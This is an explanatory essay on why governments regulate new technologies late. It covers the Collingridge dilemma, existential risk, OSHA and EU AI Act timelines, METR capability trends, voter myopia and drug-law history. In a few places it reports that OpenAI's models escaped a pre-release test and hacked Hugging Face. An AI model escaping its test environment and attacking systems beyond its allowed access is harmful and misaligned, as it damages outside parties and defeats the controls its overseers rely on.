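# Reactive regulation of new technology: why governments act late, when that helps innovation, and when it fails against existential risk

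## What reactive regulation means and why its timing is disputed

Reactive regulation means making or enforcing rules after harm has appeared. Governments have handled most new technologies this way, and in late 2026 people disagree sharply about whether they should do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI now does more of the development work. Meanwhile, the US Congress has several AI bills in circulation but no consensus on what a final law would contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, and the accord that leading technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. The European Union passed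 an AI law in 2024 but has delayed some of its most important rules, while India, Japan and several other countries have chosen light regulation or decided to wait, as The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* reports. Kornbluh sees an emergency that democracies are too slow to meet. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, sees less need for new law. Even after OpenAI's models hacked his company, he told an interviewer that the existing law on cyberattacks probably suffices if governments enforce and adapt it, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026).

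### From reacting to anticipating

Anticipatory regulation means making a rule before the harm it addresses has occurred. For example, no airline may carry passengers in a new model of airliner until an aviation authority has certified the design. Car exhaust, by contrast, was regulated reactively. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how the clean-up began only after manufacturers had put millions of dirty cars on the road.

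Much ordinary regulation is both anticipatory and reactive. Drug regulation, for example, relies on anticipatory approvals and reactive recalls. A company must show a regulator its trial results before it can sell a new medicine, and the regulator can still order the medicine off the market years later if patients suffer a side effect that the trials were too small to reveal. Legislators wrote many of today's approval requirements after a disaster, so a rule may be reactive in origin but anticipatory in how it has worked since.

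Proposals for AI fall along the same range. Delangue's is near the reactive end, as is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the engineer prof serious (2026) opposes rules based on speculation but wants a well-staffed observatory to collect reports of incidents and near misses and pass them to bodies that can act at once, where possible before anyone is harmed. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that an AI pioneer wants governments to approach AI as they do medicine or aviation, a position nearer the anticipatory end.

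Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, borrows the phrase "masterly inactivity" from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan. He distinguishes a government that lets events play out from one that holds back while it monitors a market and deals with the firms in it. He considers neither a strategy, though the second may buy time to develop one. Meanwhile, judges continue to decide cases, and their decisions create rules even when the government writes none.

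### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap created when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argued that the gap is widening because emerging technologies are accelerating while legislatures deadlock, regulations become hard to change and courts move very slowly. Some problems then fall under increasingly outdated frameworks, and others escape meaningful oversight.

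Europe's AI Act shows how rules can become outdated. The European Commission proposed it in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers then had to revise the text to cover general-purpose models. By 2026 companies were building agents, AI systems that act with little human supervision. Because the Act generally exempts tests that precede a model's release, it was unclear whether regulators could respond when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The US federal government is closer to having no oversight. Dozens of AI safety bills in Congress have not received a vote, although several states have passed their own laws.

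Not everyone regards the gap between technology and law as a problem. The writer Larry Downes gave the idea its best-known wording in 2009, when he said that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally. He largely welcomed the gap, as Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, points out on the blog Technology Liberation Front.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments could steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge writes in a line quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

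*Social Control of Technological Risks* traces both halves to the same cause. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once people use it widely and adjust their lives to it. That adjustment also creates the later resistance, because firms and users then have a stake in keeping things as they are. Chesterman gives the example of the car. In 1906, a Royal Commission studied the dangers that motor cars might bring to British roads and predicted that the main one would be dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and attempts to cut them continually face economic and political obstacles.

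The example of the car suggests that the dilemma is distinct from the pacing problem, although Thierer calls it simply a restatement with more stress on social causes. The commissioners of 1906 worried about dust because nobody yet knew what a world full of cars would be like, not because Parliament was slow. A legislature that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know which law to pass for a technology whose harms had yet to appear. Speed helps with Collingridge's difficulty only between the first good evidence of harm and the point at which the technology has become too entrenched to change. The length of that interval varies a great deal from one technology to another.

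The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds. New machines often carry hazards that scientists already understand, such as combustion fumes or toxic waste. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the strongest case of his dilemma, has proved more manageable than he expected, because designers could build in several layers of backup and a small number of technically competent operators ran the plants. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the 1986 disaster and will cause perhaps 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article finds risks harder to manage where the capabilities involved are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits AI well.

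Thierer also takes the dilemma to imply that a technology should be strictly controlled while it is young. But Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast the harms, and he focused on making mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling list the measures he favoured, including keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and managing entrenchment. For instance, a society can change course more easily if it relies on a system of many small units rather than a few huge ones.

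### Existential risk

A mistake can be corrected only if someone is left to correct it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Bostrom (2002) reached this definition in *Existential Risks* by sorting risks by scope, the size of the group in danger, and intensity, how badly its members would fare. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or cope with it, whereas a "terminal" one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects.

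| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Regulators spend most of their time in the upper rows of Bostrom's grid, on matters such as faulty brakes or a polluted river. A catastrophe can also be global and still endurable. Bostrom put a world war fought with conventional weapons in that class, though he added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so relegated planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom's grid is open to that objection as a guide to what deserves moral concern, but the high bar matters for the timing of regulation because a government that survives a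 disaster can still write the rule it should have had.

Bostrom's definition also includes dangers that later turn out to be imaginary. Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared that it might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time.

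Warnings about AI do not always separate these categories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. That phrase could include disasters that humanity would survive. Anthropic's draft share prospectus, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more specific, saying that the companies themselves concede a good chance that human life ends if they build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

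### Precaution and permission

The precautionary principle is the view that protection against serious harm should not wait for proof of that harm. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version is milder than the principle's reputation suggests, because it covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures, and states need only act according to their capabilities. Chesterman notes that some versions go further and require whoever claims that an activity is safe to prove it.

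Permissionless innovation is the view that governments should allow new products by default and deal with problems as they arise. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology in advance. He mainly argues that basing policy on worst cases prevents the best ones, and that the public rarely notices the loss because the missing services were never invented. He also holds that people learn from trial and error, including failures, and usually adapt to new technology by changing their habits and norms. Where they do not, he generally prefers targeted use of existing law to a new licensing scheme. He makes an exception for inventions that someone can show, with a compelling case, will bring serious harm to society. In Technology Liberation Front's *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he adds that most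 people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and that they rarely call for abolishing any law or agency.

Opponents tend to attack the precautionary principle in its strictest form. Thierer defines it as the belief that society should hold back innovations until their developers can prove that they will cause no harm. Few products could pass that test, and the Rio text does not impose it. Chesterman summarises other critics, who consider the weak form a truism, because hardly anyone demands scientific certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form self-defeating, because precautions can do harm too.

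As their proponents state them, the two attitudes overlap more than the dispute suggests. Both permit early action when there is clear evidence of a serious harm. They differ when the possible harm is grave but the evidence is thin, because Thierer's default then lets the technology proceed, while the Rio text does not accept uncertainty as a reason to delay action.

Chesterman would reserve the precautionary principle for such cases. He thinks it suits the possibility that a general AI turns on its makers, where both the nature and the probability of the harm are uncertain. He would not apply it to self-driving cars, because crashes are familiar and regulators can compare the new danger with that of human drivers. Even so, he judged in 2023 that stopping well short of general AI would be excessive, because such systems seemed far beyond existing capacities. That judgement already looks dated,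 since by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were calling for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Why governments are slow, and whether they should be faster

Arguments about timing often mix the factual question of why governments are slow with the judgement of whether they should be faster. Procedure, politics and incentives explain the slowness, but the judgement depends on how much harm a delay does and what people learn during it.

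In April 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later it had stalled. According to The Indian Express, some members preferred to leave so technical a subject until after the midterm elections, others were reluctant to restrain an industry that Trump wanted to keep free of regulation, and companies lobbied hard throughout. None of these reasons was a judgement that waiting would produce a better law. The delay might still turn out well if the bill was aimed at the wrong danger, as a 1906 law on cars would have been if it had targeted road dust. A government that waits for good reasons, and studies the technology in the meantime, can still act too late.

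## How long it takes to make a rule, and where the time goes

The AI testing bill that Trahan and Obernolte drafted stalled before it became law. Even if Congress had passed it, the slower part might have come afterward, because many statutes leave the details to an agency, whose rules must go through several more stages before anyone has to obey them. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites an estimate that agency officials write more than 90% of modern American law.

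### From statute to inspection

Workplace safety has unusually good data on how long rules take to make. Under a 1970 statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues standards on hazards such as asbestos and unguarded machinery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the 58 significant standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding at construction sites, took about 19 years.

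OSHA took roughly 54 months on average to publish a proposal, more than half the total time it took to make a standard. In that time its staff must show that a hazard poses a significant risk, and that every affected industry has the technical means to control it and can afford to. They gather much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, but employers may turn them away. An industry-wide survey takes at least a year to develop and get approved. If a standard would cost small businesses a lot, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months. These steps make the standard more accurate and spare employers from rules they could not follow.

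The White House's Office of Management and Budget then reviews the draft, including its estimated costs and benefits. This review gives an elected president some control over unelected officials. A witness told senators in 2012 that the review takes a few months to a few years for an OSHA rule, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*. Long reviews may be unusual, though. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 environmental rules that found almost no meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took.

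After publishing a proposal, OSHA takes another 39 months on average to finish the rule. Anyone may comment, and at OSHA's hearings opponents may cross-examine witnesses before a judge. This stage lets the people a rule would affect object to it, and they often know things that the agency does not. This stage has also become much more thorough. In 1959 the National Park Service dealt with all comments on a rule for two parks in one sentence. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words in reply to comments on a rule about signs and structures in one Washington park, as Yackee and Yackee found.

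Opponents then have 60 days to challenge the final rule in court, and much of OSHA's caution comes from earlier defeats. The quickest of the 58 standards, which took 15 months, covered more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing limits. Officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again.

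OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately, but courts blocked or overturned, in whole or in part, five of the nine it issued between 1971 and 1983. In the last case, on asbestos, OSHA projected that six months of tighter limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found the projection too uncertain to establish a grave danger. An agency that tried to regulate a harm nobody had yet suffered would probably face a stronger version of the same objection.

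After finishing a rule, an agency still has to explain and enforce it. Guidance is quicker to publish than a rule because it can skip the comment stage, but it does not bind anyone. In 2006 campaigners asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a popcorn flavouring linked to severe lung disease. OSHA published alerts and bulletins instead, and had still not proposed a standard six years later, although manufacturers had by then improved ventilation or changed ingredients. OSHA is responsible for more than 8 million worksites and has enough staff to visit only a fraction of them each year. The federal mine safety agency must inspect every mine at least twice a year, and knows its industry better as a result.

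Some of the delay has little to do with accuracy or fairness. OSHA's political heads typically stay for about three years, and new ones tend to change the agency's priorities. In the late 1990s, OSHA delayed work on other standards by putting nearly 50 full-time standards staff, instead of the usual five, on one ergonomics rule that Congress then cancelled.

Delays in regulation can be deadly. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour policy, federal investigators urged OSHA to regulate combustible dust. Two years later, there was still no rule when a sugar-dust explosion in Georgia killed 14 workers. Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. The nine standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines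 may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether rulemaking has "ossified"

Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has ossified, meaning that the courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies take far too long to make rules or avoid making them. Yackee and Yackee tested this by collecting the rules that the Department of the Interior, which manages parks, wildlife and public land, proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990.

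The Interior Department slowed down after 1976, finishing only about 40% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, compared with about 80% before. But even in the later period it finished 65% within a year and 90% within about two. Fewer than 1% of all its rules took five years or more. It completed nearly nine in ten proposals in both periods, and its yearly output of rules rose by more than half.

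Other evidence supports this. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and largely rejected the ossification thesis. They found signs that procedural requirements speed rules up at first but may slow down proposals that have already been pending for a long time. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and again found agencies issuing many rules.

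Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, disputes this measure. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he proposes judging agencies by whether they meet the deadlines in their statutes, which they rarely do.

Much of this disagreement arises because people count different rules and start timing them at different stages. The Interior figures begin with a published proposal, so they leave out the stage that takes OSHA longest. Averages also mix routine rules with contested ones. Interior's wildlife service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of those on endangered species, which can involve difficult science and bitter politics. OSHA is slow even for a federal agency, taking 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, and a quarter of its standards take ten years or more, according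 to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* warns against generalising from such cases, and the warning is fair. But a binding rule on frontier AI would be technical, expensive and fiercely contested, so the slow cases are probably the better guide to how long it would take.

Agencies can also speed up when legislators want them to. The Interior Department's Bureau of Mines usually proposed three or four rules a year in the 1960s. After Congress ordered better safety standards for coal mines in 1969, the bureau proposed 21 in 1971.

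### The timetable of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text. The AI Act, which was adopted this way, applies in phases.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2023 | Parliament approves its version, after the release of ChatGPT | 26 |
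| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | First bans apply, including on some predictive policing | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | First duties for high-risk systems | 80 |
| August 2028 | Remaining duties for high-risk systems | 88 |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. April 2021 to December 2027 is 80 months. Legislators needed the first 40 to bring the Act into force. The rest is time for companies and regulators to prepare, which the Omnibus lengthened.

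Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late, but those rules took effect before the high-risk rules in the Commission's original plan. Even so, the Commission could not enforce the general-purpose rules until 45 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It can now evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

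### How far AI moves in 80 months

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. From the results it estimates each model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is how long a task takes a human when the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. The AI is usually several times faster than the human, and the time horizon doesn't measure its working time.

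METR (2026) published doubling times for the horizons of leading models in January. The doubling time depends on the starting year because progress has sped up. Eighty months is 2,432 days, at 30.4 days per month, and dividing that by the doubling time in days gives the number of doublings.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Doublings in 80 months |
|---|---|---|---|
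| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 18.6 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 27.3 |

Only the first trend covers the whole period since the Commission's proposal. It implies 12.4 doublings, which would multiply task length by about 5,400. A doubling time of 196 days for the first 20 months and 131 days for the other 60 gives about 17 doublings (3.1 plus 13.9). The 27 doublings in the bottom row are too many, because task length was not doubling that fast in 2021. The last year of each calculation is a projection.

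METR puts the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon doubled more than six times in those 32 months. By then, the EU's high-risk duties were still two years away.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that doublings are not equally hard for AI, with the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

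The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real work AI can do is growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies. The 5,400-fold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much more useful or dangerous AI has become. But it does show that if a rule were tied to what models could do in 2021, AI systems would be very different by the time companies had to comply. A law against fraud does not become outdated in this way, because it applies whatever tool the fraudster uses.

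### The shortage of expertise

Regulators spend much of their time finding out what firms already know, as OSHA does through site visits. The knowledge gap is wider for AI. Brookings' 2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation* warns that AI can change too fast for the federal government's expertise and legal powers to keep up. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, concluded that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that companies should set reasonable boundaries themselves. The commentary rejects his proposal because self-regulation had already failed to protect privacy and competition online.

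Money helps to explain the gap. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Industry also supplies a growing share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, up from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Lawmakers need the industry witnesses' knowledge, but those witnesses work for companies with a stake in the rules.

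Making firms disclose more helps only if someone in government can judge what they disclose. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that audits and technical assessments without that expertise produce only the appearance of oversight. Developers themselves often cannot tell exactly what their models are doing. Independent testers also struggle to measure what models can do. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

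### Whether the law really lags

In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm reject the idea that technology advances while the law struggles to keep up, which they call the "law-lag narrative", a term from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff. They point out that governments have promoted AI for years through research grants, tax breaks and national strategies. The Commission's draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose AI partly because large technology companies lobbied for the exclusion, so the gap that ChatGPT later exposed was not only a failure of foresight.

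This is a good argument against treating AI's speed as beyond human control, but it is weaker evidence that the law keeps up. A government that pays to speed up a technology without also speeding up its rulemaking makes the pacing problem worse.

A second objection is that much of the necessary law already exists. In 2023 four federal agencies announced that they would apply existing statutes to AI, and Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Dickinson and Frazier add that courts can apply the law on defamation or defective products to AI without waiting for a legislature.

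OSHA's experience suggests that regulators can sometimes use general law instead of writing a new rule. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. OSHA used this duty against Walmart after a crowd of holiday shoppers crushed a worker to death in 2008, without needing a specific standard on crowds. But OSHA must prove that the industry already recognises the hazard, so the duty is hard to use when a danger is only emerging. Existing law therefore suits AI versions of familiar harms, such as fraud or discrimination, better than unprecedented ones.

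Slowness can also be deliberate. Procedures that make an agency move slowly and in public give elected politicians time to step in before the agency changes the status quo, according to research that Yackee and Yackee cite. Dickinson and Frazier call slowness a virtue where haste would lock in mistakes. The fate of OSHA's 15-month standard supports them, since a rule made too quickly to take proper account of the evidence may not survive. However, their argument assumes that society can tolerate whatever harm occurs in the meantime.

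Legislatures can act fast, at least on harms they recognise, as American states have shown with AI. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). In 2020 they had passed fewer than ten. Nearly all states now prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half have laws on deceptive AI content in election campaigns. Fewer have addressed the dangers of frontier AI, although California passed a law on the largest developers in 2025.

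Some state AI laws have been blocked or delayed after they passed. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free speech grounds, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the state then postponed the law's main deadlines to mid-2026 while legislators considered changes, so companies still did not have to comply at the end of 2025.

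## Why politicians usually act after a disaster

American states outlawed sexual deepfakes quickly once they began to harm people. Politicians gain much less from preventing a harm that nobody has suffered yet. Some of the best evidence comes from American spending on natural disasters, because researchers can compare government spending before and after a disaster with how people then voted.

### What voters reward

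In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for nearly every US county across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for the national swing, recent disaster damage and the county's previous vote. A county's permanent features, such as lying in a hurricane zone or always voting Republican, therefore cannot explain the results.

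Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, even when the government began and finished a project within a single presidential term, so the reason is not simply that a later president gets the credit. Voters also did not respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election. By "myopic", Healy and Malhotra mean that voters will not pay for protection until a disaster has happened, not that they forget quickly.

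From 1985 to 2004, the federal government also spent more on disaster relief than on preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness. Raising it by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Since damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, this saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one four-year cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, counting each cycle at about two-thirds of the one before to allow for interest and wear. This brought the total to about $15 per dollar. On that estimate, spending one more dollar per American in the 2000 cycle would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

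The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 figure. That figure is also an average, and a government that funds its most urgent projects first will save less with the next dollar. Still, even $3 saved per dollar spent is a good return, and politicians were passing it up.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and did not ask people what they wanted. When Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention before relief and 20% said the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The survey also described a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to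 pay for disaster spending. Respondents rewarded this governor 3.3 times as much for prevention as for relief.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of the 11 that legislatures put on general election ballots, a slightly higher rate than for legislative referendums as a whole. The sample is small, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

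These findings are compatible if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents whether the governor had increased spending on prevention. Outside the study, voters see rescues on the news but seldom see a report about a levee that held. Legislators may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Either way, politicians who want votes have little reason to fund prevention.

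The two explanations suggest different remedies. If voters are just uninformed, publicity should help, and some evidence suggests it does. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster prevention and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways.

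### Who benefits from prevention and who pays for it

People know when they have received disaster relief. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as money to clear debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending goes to individuals, and the rest is collective. Nobody can tell which family's house would have flooded without a new barrier, and Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that prevention lacks sympathetic, identifiable beneficiaries.

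Safety rules also have organised opponents. Taxpayers share the cost of a flood barrier, and construction firms welcome the contract, but a safety rule puts much of its cost on particular companies, which know what they stand to lose and can afford lobbyists. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the politics of such laws "entrepreneurial", because someone has to rouse a large, scattered public whose members would each gain a little against a small group that would lose a lot. Healy and Malhotra's results on spending therefore probably understate how weak the incentive is to regulate in advance. Companies lobbied hard against the AI testing bill that Trahan and Obernolte drafted, while the people it might have protected had no way of knowing that they would benefit.

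### Focusing events and policy windows

A disaster can change these incentives for a while. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. A focusing event puts a problem on the political agenda, gives it identifiable victims, and makes it harder for an industry to insist that the danger is remote.

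Attention alone rarely changes policy. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a major policy change requires three things that usually develop separately. People must recognise a problem, specialists must have a workable proposal, and the political mood must be favourable. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, often briefly. Advocates can then present an existing proposal as the answer to the new problem, even if they wrote it to solve another one.

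California's flood defences are a good example. In January 2005 experts called the levees in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale work had to wait. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Supporters cited Katrina on the ballot. In Los Angeles County, 67% of voters supported the measure, although most of the money would be spent outside the county.

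Public attention then faded, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so these figures exaggerate the fall, but it was probably still large. Much the same had happened after Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965. The federal government began improving the levees and planned to finish by 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

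Most disasters don't create an opportunity to change policy. Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county had no significant effect on how much the government then spent on preparedness there. They suspect that only the most prominent disasters, such as Katrina, change policy. A prominent event can also lead governments to spend too much, and they suggest that airline security after the September 11 attacks may be an example.

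### Two drug disasters and the laws that followed

Two disasters shaped much of today's American drug law. By the 1930s many people agreed that the 1906 food and drug law was obsolete, but the bill to replace it spent five years in Congress, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The law did not require a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

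The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and, with help from state and local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Its legal basis for the seizures was the product's name, Elixir Sulfanilamide. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

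One mother wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt describing her daughter's death and begging him to prevent such sales. The deaths led legislators to add a section to the stalled bill requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The disaster also prompted Congress to pass the bill, which Roosevelt signed in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

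The 1962 law began with hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired a subcommittee on monopoly, opened in 1959. He thought that patients were paying too much for drugs and that advertisements misled them. His original bill aimed to lower prices and did not attract enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy.

The thalidomide disaster saved Kefauver's bill. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had prescribed the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. But the manufacturer had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and 17 American babies were born with deformities linked to the drug. Kefauver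 alerted the press to the danger in July 1962 to revive his bill, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Legislators removed most of the price provisions and added others that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed the new version unanimously on 2 October 1962, as the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts. The case fits Kingdon's theory closely because the tragedy drew attention, Kefauver already had a bill, and hardly any politician wanted to vote against drug safety that autumn.

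The law only partly fit the disaster, however. Its most famous provision let the FDA demand proof that a drug works, when previously it could demand only proof of safety, as Greene and Podolsky (2012) explain in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*. But thalidomide was unsafe, and the safety review that Congress created in 1938 had already kept it off the American market. Other provisions were more relevant. Patients in trials now had to give informed consent, and companies needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas before they could start if the agency did not object within 60 days. Economists still argue about how many useful drugs the proof-of-efficacy requirement has kept from patients.

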